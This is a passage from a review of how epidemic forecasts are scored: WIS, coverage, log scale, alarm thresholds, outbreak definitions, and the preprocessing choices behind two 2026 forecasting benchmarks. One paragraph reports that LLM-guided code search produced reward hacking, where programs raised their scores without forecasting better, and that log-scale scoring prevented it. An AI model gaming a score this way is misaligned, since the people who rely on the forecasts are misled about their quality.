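Raw WIS values, like raw absolute errors, are on the scale of the data, so they can't be compared directly between papers that use different data. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) scores forecasts of virus in sewage, and its WIS can't be compared with one for patient data. WIS also depends on which prediction intervals are scored. FluSight's 23 quantiles make 11 intervals and a median, while *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* uses only the 50% and 90% intervals and the median.

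### When the forecast has one known use

The most common version of the WIS gives every quantile equal weight. A particular user may care about only one of them. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) works from the decision to the score. Suppose that reserving a bed costs $C$ whether or not anyone uses it, and that each patient without a bed costs $L$. The hospital does best to reserve beds up to the quantile at level

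$$\tau = 1-\frac{C}{L}$$

If a missing bed costs ten times as much as a reserved one, $\tau$ is 0.9, the upper end of an 80% interval. The hospital therefore reserves 140 beds under the wide forecast above and 110 under the narrow one. If one week in ten is a surge week, both forecasts cost the hospital an average of 160 times the price of reserving one bed, although the narrow forecast has the better WIS. If three weeks in ten are surge weeks, the average cost is 200 times that price under the wide forecast and 260 times under the narrow one.

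When a forecast serves one known decision, the best score is the loss that results from acting on it, and WIS is only a rough substitute. CDC's forecasts have many users with different losses, so an all-purpose score makes more sense there, as long as readers don't assume that the top-scoring model is best for every hospital.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's intervals. If a model's 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes, its stated uncertainty is about right. In the example above, the wide and narrow forecasts have the same coverage because both contain 105 and miss 160. Coverage can show whether a model is overconfident, but a model can improve it by giving wider intervals.

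*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) reports both coverage and WIS for every model that submitted regularly. In 2021–22, the 95% intervals of UMass-trends_ensemble contained 97% of outcomes, and those of CMU-TimeSeries contained 90%. CMU-TimeSeries had the best WIS of all 23 models, even though its coverage was further from the ideal 95%.

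Average coverage can hide poor forecasts in the weeks that matter most. Over the 2022–23 season, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. In the worst week for each horizon, they contained only 29% and 15%. Papers and hubs should therefore report coverage by week as well as overall, particularly since states tend to surge together and a model that misses one state's surge will often miss many.

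### Relative WIS and the weeks that models skip

CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) uses relative WIS as its main score. A value below 1 means that a model did better than the reference forecast. The ensemble ranked 7th of 39 models.

Relative scores are comparable only if they use the same reference. FluSight uses the last-value baseline, with intervals built from past week-to-week changes, while *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA. If ARIMA had a relative WIS of 0.8 against FluSight's baseline on the same forecasts, a model that scored 0.9 against ARIMA would score 0.72 against the baseline.

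Teams also miss some weeks, which distorts average scores. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, an analysis of combined COVID-19 forecasts, notes that WIS values tend to be lower when cases are few, so a model that covers only quiet periods looks better than it is. In the next invented example, model B skips the two peak weeks.

| | Quiet week 1 | Quiet week 2 | Peak week 1 | Peak week 2 | Average WIS |
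|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 40 | 40 | 24.5 |
| Model B | 11 | 11 | none | none | 11 |

Model B has by far the lowest average, but it lost to both rivals in every week it forecast. Hubs correct for this with pairwise comparisons. For each pair of models $i$ and $j$, the evaluators average the scores over only the forecasts that both models made, and divide one average by the other to get $\theta_{ij}$. Each model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its ratios, which *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a paper on COVID-19 in England, writes as

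$$\theta_i=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\theta_{ij}\right)^{1/M}$$

where $M$ is the number of models and a model's ratio to itself is 1. Dividing by the baseline's figure then puts the baseline at 1.

Model A's ratio is 24.5/30 = 0.82 against the baseline and 9/11 = 0.82 against model B. Model B's ratios are 1.10 against the baseline and 1.22 against model A. The overall figures relative to the baseline are 0.84 for model A and 1.06 for model B, which puts the models in the right order.

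Correcting for missing forecasts can change whether a model beats the baseline. In 2022–23, InfluPaint had an average WIS of 61.1, better than the baseline's 67.7, but it submitted only 76% of the forecasts, apparently skipping harder ones, and its relative WIS of 1.05 was worse than the baseline's. VTSanghani-ExogModel submitted 80%, apparently skipping easier ones. Its average WIS of 72.3 was worse than the baseline's, but its relative WIS of 0.98 was better.

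When every model has submitted every forecast, a model's pairwise figure is its score divided by the baseline's. If some forecasts are missing, adding or removing one model can slightly change the other models' figures. CDC limits this effect by excluding models that submitted less than 75% of the forecasts.

### Natural or logarithmic scale

If a model forecasts 4,500 admissions in a state that records 5,000, and 25 in a state that records 50, its errors are 500 and 25, and the large state accounts for 95% of the combined error. If the evaluator takes natural logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, the errors are 0.11 and 0.69, and the small state accounts for 87%.

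Bosse and colleagues argue that evaluations should include scores on the logarithmic scale because epidemics grow by multiplication. If admissions reach 200, forecasts of 100 and 400 are wrong by the same factor, but their absolute errors are 100 and 200. Scoring on the natural scale therefore penalises a model more for overestimating growth than for underestimating it. On the logarithmic scale, both errors are 0.69. When a forecast is close to the outcome, the logarithmic error is roughly a percentage error, but unlike the usual percentage error, it keeps the score proper.

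Bosse and colleagues compared scores on the natural and logarithmic scales for seven models that had submitted forecasts to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. Scores on the natural scale were worst where models overshot a peak. On the logarithmic scale, missing the start of a new wave while cases were still low mattered more. Averaged over many forecasts, the models' relative scores differed considerably between the two scales, though the hub's ensemble ranked first on both.

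Bracher and colleagues had already defended the natural scale, arguing that a score should give most weight to the places and weeks with the most patients. Small counts also cause trouble on the logarithmic scale. The logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so evaluators usually add 1 to every number first. Predicting 3 cases where there were none then gives an error of 1.39, which is larger than the 1.20 for predicting 300 where there were 1,000.

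Adding 10 instead of 1 changes these errors to 0.26 and 1.18. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that this constant affects the rankings and suggest plotting its effect before choosing its value. When they added only 0.001, the smallest countries got the largest weight in the average.

Mathis and colleagues at CDC then tried both scales on their own data. They found the same five models at the top either way and concluded that the scale made no notable difference. Their results for 2022–23 support this for the leading models but not for the rest.

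| Model | Relative WIS, natural scale | Relative WIS, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| InfluPaint | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

Switching from the natural to the logarithmic scale moves JHU_IDD-CovidSP from last of 18 to sixth, probably because a few very large misses dominated its average on the natural scale. VTSanghani-ExogModel and InfluPaint also change sides relative to the baseline. For 2021–22, Mathis and colleagues state that every team kept its rank, but in their table CU-ensemble scores 1.08 on the natural scale and 0.98 on the logarithmic one, which moves it from behind the baseline to ahead of it.

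CDC's researchers have since used the logarithmic scale themselves. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* scores forecasts of hospital admissions by relative WIS on the logarithmic scale. For the older seasons, when the target was outpatient visits, it uses a form of the logarithmic score instead, so readers can't tell from its figures whether forecasts got better or worse when the target changed.

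A newer argument for logarithms comes from automated model building. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes, tests and improves forecasting programs. In tests on past data, scoring the programs on the logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, where a program raises its score without forecasting better. Preventing this matters more as software optimizes models for a score much more aggressively than people would.

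"Log" and "relative" don't always refer to the same calculation. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a paper on West Nile virus, reports what it calls relative WIS on the log scale and credits the convention to FluSight. But it computes WIS on the original numbers and then takes the logarithm of its ratio to the baseline's WIS, so a model that beats the baseline scores below 0 instead of below 1. Taking the logarithm of the ratio can't change which of two models scores better, but computing WIS on logged counts can. Bosse and colleagues also caution against taking logarithms of individual WIS values before averaging them, which in their simulation made an overconfident forecast score better than the true one.

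English forecasters used another scale for winter 2024–25, scoring admissions per head of population. This stops regions from dominating the score just because more people live there, but regions with severe epidemics still count for more than those with mild ones.

The natural scale is the better guide for a national agency buying supplies, because most of the need is in the large states. The logarithmic scale is more useful to a small state that wants warning of a winter wave. If two models swap ranks when the scale changes, there is no good reason to call either one the better forecaster in general.

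### Accuracy, sensitivity and precision

Some models raise an alarm when they expect an outbreak instead of predicting a number, and papers on them report accuracy, sensitivity and precision. Accuracy usually means the share of correct answers, as it did for PandemicLLM's five categories of change. But *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a study of Hong Kong, counts a weekly forecast as accurate if it falls within 25% of the observed value, with a looser rule for weeks with little influenza. An accuracy of 60% in that study doesn't measure how often a model would have raised the right alarm.

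To score alarms, researchers sort all the weeks into a table with two rows and two columns. Suppose that 10 weeks out of 100 are outbreak weeks and that a model gives these results:

| | Outbreak week | Other week |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 9 |
| No alarm | 2 | 81 |

- Sensitivity is the share of outbreaks that the model caught, here 8/10 = 0.8.
- Specificity is the share of other weeks in which it correctly stayed quiet, 81/90 = 0.9.
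- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that were right, 8/17 = 0.47.
- Accuracy is the share of all weeks that the model got right, 89/100 = 0.89.

A model that never raised an alarm would miss every outbreak, yet its accuracy would be slightly higher, at 0.90. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when outbreaks are rare.

Now take the same alarm to a place where 40 weeks in 100 are outbreak weeks. It catches 32 of the 40 and raises 6 false alarms in the other 60, so its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Its precision is now 32/38 = 0.84. For sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $p$ of outbreak weeks,

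$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

Two alarms could therefore be equally good even if one paper reports a precision of 0.84 and another reports 0.47. If both papers give sensitivity and specificity, a reader can use the formula to calculate each alarm's precision at the same outbreak frequency. This comparison still assumes that outbreaks in the two places are equally easy to detect.

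### The alarm threshold

Most alarms compare a number with a threshold, and choosing the threshold means trading missed outbreaks against false alarms. In *Optimizing Dengue Surveillance Thresholds in Malaysia*, Singh, Md. Iderus and colleagues (2026) tested a range of thresholds on national dengue counts. They set each week's threshold at the average for that week in three earlier years plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much those years differed. They computed both on logarithms of the counts. An alarm also required more cases than in the week before.

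| Multiple of the standard deviation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The highest threshold has the best precision and accuracy, but it misses more than three quarters of outbreak weeks. Singh and colleagues chose 0.5 because it had the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A health department that can check false alarms cheaply might reasonably prefer a lower threshold, and one that sends out spraying teams for every alarm might want a higher one.

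They classified 42 of their 260 weeks, or 16%, as outbreak weeks, so an alarm that never went off would have had an accuracy of 0.84, better than the 0.79 of the threshold they recommend. At that frequency, the formula above gives the recommended threshold a precision of about 0.39. The reported precision is 0.35, which would fit a frequency of about 14%. Readers could quickly find the source of this small difference if the paper gave the four counts from the two-by-two table.

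### What counts as an outbreak

Sensitivity, specificity and precision depend on which weeks the researchers label as outbreaks. Singh and colleagues label a week as an outbreak if cases have risen twice in a row and are at least 10% higher than two weeks earlier. Under this rule, a small rise from a low level counts as an outbreak, but a long plateau at a very high level doesn't.

The definition also counts a week as an outbreak only if cases rose, so requiring a rise before raising an alarm can remove false alarms but not correct ones. Part of the improvement that Singh and colleagues credit to this requirement comes from that overlap, and a different definition of an outbreak could make the improvement smaller. They say that their figures compare alarms under one shared definition and don't measure how well the alarms detect outbreaks in absolute terms.

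Countries also define a dengue outbreak differently. *Sharing experiences*, a 2013 comparison of dengue surveillance in ten countries, found a fairly consistent definition in only six. Colombia and the Dominican Republic set the threshold at two standard deviations above the average of the previous five years. In Brazil, one definition was more than 300 cases per 100,000 people, and in Mexico, two or more connected cases in one locality could count as an outbreak. The Maldives had no definition.

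In *Dengue disease outbreak definitions are implicitly variable*, Brady, Smith and colleagues (2015) applied 102 outbreak definitions to the same monthly dengue counts from Brazil's 27 states to measure how much the choice of definition matters. The definitions differed in how they calculated the expected number of cases, how many past years they used, whether they left out earlier outbreak years, and how far and for how many months cases had to exceed the expected number.

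Even after excluding the most extreme 5% of definitions, two outbreak definitions could differ by as many as 10 outbreaks in one nine-year series, and by as much as 65% in the proportion of cases they assigned to outbreaks. The starting date of a single outbreak could differ by seven or eight months, so the same alarm could be months early under one definition and months late under another.

Using one definition of an outbreak everywhere didn't solve the problem, since it picked out very different kinds of outbreak in different states. Brady and colleagues still consider a clear definition essential, because without one nobody can compare the sensitivity and specificity of predictive models.

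Scores also depend on which cases are used to define an outbreak. *Alarm Variables for Dengue Outbreaks*, a study in Asia and Latin America, found that alarms predicted outbreaks significantly better when outbreaks were defined by hospitalized cases rather than probable ones. A model can therefore appear to improve because its developers switched from probable to hospitalized cases.

Two papers on outbreak alarms can be compared only if they define outbreaks the same way, using the same type of case, and have the same lead time. The Malaysian alarm uses a week's cases to judge that same week, which is much easier than warning a month ahead. The papers also need to count in the same way. If an outbreak lasts ten weeks and the alarm goes off only in the third, its sensitivity is 1 when researchers count outbreaks and 0.1 when they count weeks.

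Even then, comparing the models at one threshold each may only reflect how cautious the two teams were. If both papers published the weekly case counts and alarm levels for the same places and years, a reader could apply one outbreak definition to both. The reader could then adjust the thresholds until both models gave the same number of false alarms a year, and see which one caught more outbreaks.

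## How much do preprocessing and test design change the ranking?

Two teams that use the same score can still rank models differently because they prepare the data and run the test differently. Two open benchmarks published in May 2026 gave opposite results for the simplest baseline forecast. In one, no trained model beat the last-value baseline on even half of its forecasts. In the other, a baseline called "Naive" had the highest median errors of 15 models.

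### The two benchmarks

*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested 14 methods on 11 datasets. One dataset covers influenza-like illness in the United States, and the others date from the COVID-19 pandemic. Eleven of the methods are neural networks that combine data from several places. Many of these are graph neural networks, which treat each place as a point and pass information between neighbouring points. The other three forecast each place separately: ARIMA, the last-value baseline and DLinear, which splits a series into a smooth trend and a remainder and fits a linear formula to each.

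Lyu and colleagues scored periods of rapidly rising cases separately, because a baseline that repeats the latest value should do badly then. All but two methods still did significantly worse than that baseline, with errors up to 12% higher.

*EpiCastBench* covers 40 datasets, including 21 on COVID-19 and nine on dengue. Its 15 models include DLinear, decision-tree methods, several neural networks and two time-series foundation models, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. The foundation models did best. When models were ranked by mean absolute scaled error on the shortest forecasts, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.0 and TimesFM 2.4, while no other model did better than 5.7.

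DLinear did worse than the baseline in the first benchmark, but in the second its average rank was better than Naive's (8.8 against 10.3).

### What "Naive" means in EpiCastBench

The paper describes Naive as a model that repeats the last observation, but the errors published for Naive don't fit that description. The mismatch is clearest in the dengue data for Malaysia.

The Malaysian dataset has 305 weeks. Counts in the last 12 must be almost all zero, since Chronos-2 and the LSTM both missed by less than 0.1 cases a week on average. A last-value baseline forecasting the final four weeks would start from one of these near-zero weeks and make almost no error, but Naive missed by 59.4 cases.

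The average of all the training weeks does fit. If the final weeks add no cases, the total stays the same, so the average depends only on the number of weeks.

| Forecast length | Training weeks | Reported error of Naive | Error if Naive forecasts the training average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 301 | 59.4 | 59.4 (starting point) |
| 8 weeks | 297 | 60.2 | 59.4 × 301/297 = 60.2 |
| 12 weeks | 293 | 61.0 | 59.4 × 301/293 = 61.0 |

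The Czech COVID-19 data support the same conclusion. The Naive model missed by 217 cases a day per region in the last week of May 2024, while most of the other models missed by fewer than two. Darts, the software library behind the benchmark, includes a simple model that forecasts the training average, so the code probably uses that one. The code is public, so anyone can check this.

If this is right, the two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because DLinear lost to the last-value baseline in SpatialEpiBench and beat a long-run average in EpiCastBench. The foundation models' lead over Naive is also less informative than it looks. They may well beat the last-value baseline, but EpiCastBench hasn't tested that, and SpatialEpiBench didn't include them.

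### Influenza in both benchmarks

Both benchmarks include influenza-like illness in US states. In SpatialEpiBench, every method was less accurate than the last-value baseline one week ahead, and some were slightly more accurate than it four weeks ahead. EpiCastBench has two American influenza datasets, one with 53 series and another with ten series that are apparently the federal health regions. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error, where lower is better.

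| Model | 53 series, 4 weeks | 53 series, 8 weeks | 53 series, 12 weeks | 10 series, 4 weeks | 10 series, 8 weeks | 10 series, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.75 | 3.49 | 3.39 | 3.72 |
| DLinear | 6.81 | 11.08 | 15.44 | 4.90 | 14.15 | 21.09 |
| XGBoost | 1.63 | 2.02 | 2.12 | 2.35 | 4.06 | 7.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 2.80 | 1.22 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| TimesFM | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 3.35 |

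DLinear did worse than Naive in all six columns, so its better average rank comes from other diseases. Chronos-2 did worse than Naive at 12 weeks on both datasets. On the ten series at 12 weeks, only TimesFM had a lower scaled error than Naive. Naive had the lowest mean absolute error and root mean squared error of all 15 models.

The test dates help explain these results. Both datasets end in the week of 20 September 2020, so if the test covers the last 4, 8 or 12 weeks, it starts no earlier than 5 July 2020 and falls entirely within one pandemic summer. For the 12-week forecast, each model's input would have run from late January to late June 2020, from the end of a flu season into the first months of COVID-19. The models had never trained on a period like that. Six unusual months barely change a ten-year average, which may be why Naive did so well.

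Lyu and colleagues cut their influenza data off at the end of 2019 to avoid this disruption, so the two influenza tests probably share no test weeks. Their targets also differ. One uses a rate, while the other has errors in the hundreds and so must use counts.

### Every difference between the two tests

| | SpatialEpiBench | EpiCastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Latest value | Probably the training average |
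| Trained models | 11 networks that use neighbouring places, DLinear, ARIMA | 12 models, including DLinear, tree methods and neural networks |
| Foundation models | None | Chronos-2, TimesFM |
| Input to each forecast | Last 12 observations | Last 24 observations |
| Training data | Latest 100 observations | Apparently everything before the test |
| Retraining | From scratch every 8 steps | Apparently none |
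| Settings | Grid search on the first training window | Library defaults |
| Passes through the training data | 100 | 50 |
| Horizons, daily data | 1 to 28 days | 7, 14 and 30 days |
| Horizons, weekly data | 1 to 4 weeks | 4, 8 and 12 weeks |
| Horizons, monthly data | No monthly data | 6, 12 and 24 months |
| What a horizon's score covers | Only the step at that horizon | Every step up to it |
| Averaging | Error relative to the baseline, combined across horizons | Error averaged over places, then medians and ranks across datasets |

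Any of these preprocessing or test-design choices could move a model up or down the ranking. Studies even calculate four-week error differently. If a model misses by 10, 20, 30 and 40 cases over the next four weeks, its four-week error is 40 by the method of Lyu and colleagues, which uses only the fourth week, and 25 by that of EpiCastBench, which averages all four.

The way errors are scaled and averaged can reverse a ranking within one dataset. On Canadian COVID-19 cases over seven days, DLinear had a lower root mean squared error than Naive (113 against 346) but a higher scaled error (72.5 against 6.5). A few provinces with almost no cases in the training data can outweigh all the others in the scaled error, because their errors are divided by very small numbers.

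The amount of training data is probably the most important difference after the baseline. Lyu and colleagues train on 80 of the 100 observations and validate on the other 20. For daily data, 80 observations cover less than three months, and a network that takes 12 days as input and predicts 28 days ahead gets at most 41 overlapping examples from each place. For weekly influenza data, they cover one or two winters.

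The benchmark used only one window length, a short one, and neural networks usually need many examples. Its results therefore can't separate models that forecast badly from models that had too little to learn from, and they are weak evidence about how the same networks would do with ten years of data. A short window can still be reasonable, because a COVID-19 wave from before vaccination may be a bad guide to a later one, and health agencies refit their models as new data arrive.

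Some EpiCastBench datasets are even shorter. The tuberculosis data for China have 60 monthly observations. Setting aside 24 months for testing leaves 36, which gives the neural networks only one training example, because each example needs 24 months of input and 12 of output. The LSTM's scaled error was 10.2, while random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 1.1. This result shows only that an LSTM can't learn from one example.

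### One forecast date, one split or many

The number of forecast dates also matters. Suppose that a team has 480 weeks of influenza data, a little over nine years, and can test a model in any of these ways:

| Test | Times the model is trained | Forecast dates | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed origin | 1 | 1 | The last 4 to 12 weeks |
| Single chronological split, last fifth for testing | 1 | About 90 | Under two years |
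| Rolling test, retraining every 8 weeks on the latest 100 | About 47 | About 380 | About seven years |

In a fixed-origin test, each model makes one forecast from one date. The test favors models that predict few cases if that date falls in a quiet summer, and models that predict growth if it falls just before a peak.

A single chronological split trains the model on the early part of the data, uses the next part to choose settings and tests on the rest. Because it keeps the data in time order, it need not leak information. But all the test weeks come from one stretch, often only one or two winters, and the choice of winter can decide the result, as it did for the weighted FluSight ensembles described earlier. The model also grows out of date during the test period, whereas a health department would retrain it. According to Lyu and colleagues, the papers that introduced four epidemic networks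 (Cola-GNN, EpiGNN, EpiColaGNN and EARTH) all lacked a rolling test.

A rolling test covers more seasons, but its forecasts aren't independent. The 380 dates in the example cover only about seven winters, and a model that handles one winter badly will make dozens of bad forecasts in a row. Lyu and colleagues partly account for this by resampling whole months when they calculate confidence intervals.

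The EpiCastBench paper calls its test "fixed-origin" in one place and "rolling-window" in another. Its formula for the scaled error adds up the errors from the first step after the training data to the end of the horizon, which fits a fixed origin. The Malaysian figures also fit a fixed origin, since they match training data that end exactly 4, 8 and 12 weeks before the end of the series. Readers would have to check the code to be sure which design was used.

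If the test used a fixed origin, each dataset contributes one forecast date per horizon, and those dates are not a balanced sample. Twelve of the 21 COVID-19 series end in 2023 or 2024, after the largest waves had passed. A long-run average includes those waves, so it forecasts far too many cases, and any model that continues the recent low level will easily beat it.

### Missing weeks, zeros and running totals

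Most surveillance series have gaps, and the way a team fills them can leak information. For example, a hypothetical state reports 100 cases in week 1, no figure for week 2 and 200 cases in week 3.

| | Carry the last value forward | Interpolate |
|---|---|---|
| Value filled in for week 2 | 100 | 150 |
| Baseline's error for week 3, forecast made in week 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Baseline's error for week 2, forecast made in week 1 | 0 | 50 |

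Interpolation draws a straight line between the neighbouring values, so the figure for week 2 already contains half of the rise in week 3, which a forecaster in week 2 could not have known. In this case the leak halves the baseline's error, and a model that learns to continue the slope would forecast week 3 perfectly.

Filling a missing week by carrying the last value forward uses only past data. But if the tester scores the filled week as though it were real, the last-value baseline gets a perfect score because its forecast is the same number. Teams can avoid both using future data and inflating the baseline's score by carrying values forward for the model's input and leaving filled weeks out of the score.

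EpiCastBench fills gaps in the data by carrying the last value forward, while IDOBE interpolates. The choice hardly affects EpiCastBench, because only six of its 40 datasets have gaps, with 79 missing values in total.

Zeros are a much larger problem, making up 75% of the values in the benchmark's COVID-19 data for China and 61% in those for Australia. A zero can mean that nobody fell ill or that nobody filed a report, and the two call for different treatment. Dengue circulates in Malaysia all year, so when 15 series all show almost no cases for 12 weeks, the zeros are probably missing reports. Models that forecast zero for those weeks got nearly perfect scores for matching what was probably a gap in reporting.

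Zeros also affect SpatialEpiBench, which uses the share of forecasts that beat the baseline as one of its main measures. When a zero follows a zero, the last-value baseline is exactly right and no model can beat it, so a network that forecasts 0.2 cases loses. In one dataset, 51% of values are zeros, so a model might have to beat the baseline on nearly all the other forecasts to reach a 50% share. But zeros make up less than 7% of the values in eight of the 11 datasets, so they can't explain why the baseline did so well overall.

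A dataset can also be mislabeled. EpiCastBench describes all its datasets as incidence, which means new cases, but its COVID-19 figures for India are almost certainly running totals. On that dataset, the LSTM had a mean absolute error of 1.1 million cases a day per series. Its percentage-type error was close to the maximum, which happens when a model forecasts values near zero, so the true values must have averaged about 1.1 million. No Indian state recorded a million new cases in a day. Running totals never fall and change by a tiny fraction each day, so repeating yesterday's total would give a very good forecast of today's. A low error on this dataset is therefore little evidence that a model can predict new infections.

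### Smoothing

Health agencies often report fewer cases at weekends, and many researchers smooth daily counts with a seven-day average to remove this pattern. Smoothing also makes the last-value baseline much stronger. If $x_t$ is the count on day $t$ and $S_t$ is the average of the last seven days, then

$$S_{t+1}-S_t=\frac{x_{t+1}-x_{t-6}}{7}$$

because the two averages share six days. Suppose a state reports 60 cases on Sunday and 170 on Monday, after 100 on the previous Monday. The last-value baseline for Monday misses the raw count by 110. It misses the smoothed count by only (170 − 100)/7 = 10.

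At least three of the 11 SpatialEpiBench datasets use smoothed figures: inpatient insurance claims, hospital admissions from the White House's daily reports, and doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms. Smoothing leaves a model little room to improve on the baseline one day ahead. The baseline's advantage fades as the horizon grows, and seven-day averages that are seven or more days apart share no days.

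An average of the last seven days uses only past data, but a centred average, which takes three days on each side, includes later days and leaks information to any forecast made on the middle day. Smoothing also changes the target from daily counts to weekly averages, while hospitals have to treat the patients who arrive each day. The length of the smoothing window matters too, as the EpiBench prototype showed.

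### What single choices changed

Lyu and colleagues measured the effects of several choices one at a time, so their benchmark is more useful than a comparison between papers, where those choices can all change at once.

| Choice | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Leaving zeros and outliers out of the score | Many methods improved by 10–25% |
| Ignoring zeros and outliers during training | Error fell by more than 20% for some methods and datasets |
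| Adding the day of the week or week of the year | Error fell by more than 20% for some methods and datasets |
| Adding epidemic equations to the training | Gains were often 5–15% |
| Using the best combination for each method and dataset | Error fell by 9% on average |

The gains are real but selective. No addition helped everywhere, and adding one without checking made forecasts worse more often than better.

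Calendar features give a model the weekday or week of the date it is predicting, and a small network learns a correction for each. This suits daily data with weekend dips, but it suits weekly influenza data less well when the training window has only 80 weeks, because 24 of the 52 calendar weeks appear only once. A high value in one of those weeks could reflect a seasonal pattern or one bad winter, and the training data are not enough to distinguish the two.

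During training, part of the network also fits a mechanistic epidemic model to the data, with a penalty when the fit is poor. This is meant to discourage forecasts that no epidemic could produce.

The paper calls the best combination an optimistic setting because it assumes the correct choices, while a real forecaster has to choose before seeing the results. Picking the best of several versions for each dataset also makes a method look better by luck alone. Even with this help, the methods broadly did worse than the last-value baseline, which strengthens the finding about the baseline.

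Leaving days with zeros or outliers out of the score changed the result for US COVID-19 cases, where the best versions of the methods then beat the baseline at nearly every horizon. This didn't happen on every dataset. Excluding such days makes sense because a batch of late reports can produce a spike that no model could or should predict, and squared error gives that spike enormous weight.

An outlier rule can't distinguish a reporting spike from a real surge. The usual rule, which the benchmark applies in training, drops values that fall below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the distance between the two. Suppose those percentiles are 10 and 50 admissions in a state with a long quiet season. The upper limit is 50 + 1.5 × 40 = 110, so the rule would drop a winter peak of 400 from the score.

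If the data followed a bell curve, the rule would remove about 0.7% of values, half of them at the top. In the benchmark's datasets, high outliers make up between 2% and 10% of values, and the share is about the same within outbreaks. Some of these values are probably the peaks that hospitals most need to anticipate. A team that filters its scores should also publish the unfiltered ones, as Lyu and colleagues do.

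The same concern applies to training. All the methods strongly underpredicted during outbreaks and slightly overpredicted at other times, and a network that isn't trained to fit the highest values is even less likely to forecast them.

### Unequal tuning and random seeds

Lyu and colleagues chose each network's settings by grid search (trying every combination from a list) on the first training window, then kept those settings for all later forecasts. If their influenza data start in October 2010, as EpiCastBench's do, the 20 validation weeks ran from mid-April to late August 2012. They would then have chosen the settings that worked best outside the flu season and used them for every winter that followed.

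The benchmark did no such search for ARIMA and used one fixed form. Each forecast is a mix of the latest value and a long-run average, with more weight on the average at longer horizons. This form is least suited to a rising epidemic. ARIMA's poor results in this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform if its form were chosen for each series.

EpiCastBench leaves every model at its default settings and acknowledges that tuning could improve the results. This treats the models unequally, because the developers of Chronos-2 and TimesFM had already trained and tuned them before the benchmark began, while the other networks started untrained and got 50 passes through one short dataset. On the Czech data, the Transformer missed by 221 cases a day, about as much as Naive, which suggests it had learned little more than the average. Default settings are a fair test for users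 who won't tune anything, but a poor test of which kind of model is better.

Another experiment by Lyu and colleagues shows how much tuning can improve a model. They gave a simple graph network to TusoAI, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites forecasting code and keeps the changes that reduce the error. At first, the network did about as well as the last-value baseline on influenza. After 24 hours and a budget of $20, the rewritten model beat the baseline on six of the 11 datasets. TusoAI had developed the model on one of the 11, an influenza dataset, so the result on that dataset isn't an independent test.

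The agent had instructions to use information from neighbouring places and tried more than 250 ways of doing so. The forecasts were often better when the researchers removed all of them. The improvement came from changes that might also have helped any of the rival models. If the paper had introduced this model as a new graph network and compared it with rivals tuned once, readers could easily have attributed the improvement to the information from neighbouring places.

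Chance also plays a part. A neural network starts training from random numbers and sees its examples in random order, and a random seed fixes both. Training the same network with another seed gives a different score. Suppose two networks are each trained three times:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of network A | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.47 |
| Error of network B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.47 |

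A would look better in a paper that used only seed 1, and B would look better in one that used only seed 3. EpiCastBench uses one seed, 42, for every model, which lets others repeat its figures but doesn't show how much they would change with another seed. It does test whether differences in rank across its datasets are statistically significant. The seed is unlikely to explain a large gap, such as the one between the foundation models and most of the others. The LSTM and DeepAR, a related network, had average ranks of 9.35 and 9.26 on the shortest forecasts, a gap small enough that it might come from the seed.

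The significance test also assumes that the datasets are independent. More than half of them cover the same pandemic, and the two American influenza datasets overlap in both time and place, so the 40 datasets provide less evidence than 40 independent ones would.

### Overlap between pretraining and test data

A new outbreak offers little data to learn from, so *Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues for using foundation models without further training. However, the models' original training data may have included the test data.

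Suppose a model's training data included weekly influenza figures up to 2023. If a tester hides the figures after June 2020 and asks for a forecast, the model may already have learned from the hidden figures. This is information leakage, and the tester cannot remove it with a chronological split or a rolling test.

The risk is plausible for EpiCastBench because its data come from public sources such as Johns Hopkins University and *The New York Times*, and all 40 datasets end by May 2024, while Chronos-2 dates from 2025. Even without exact overlap, a collection that includes web searches for "fever" or hospital figures from a neighbouring country records the timing of the same waves.

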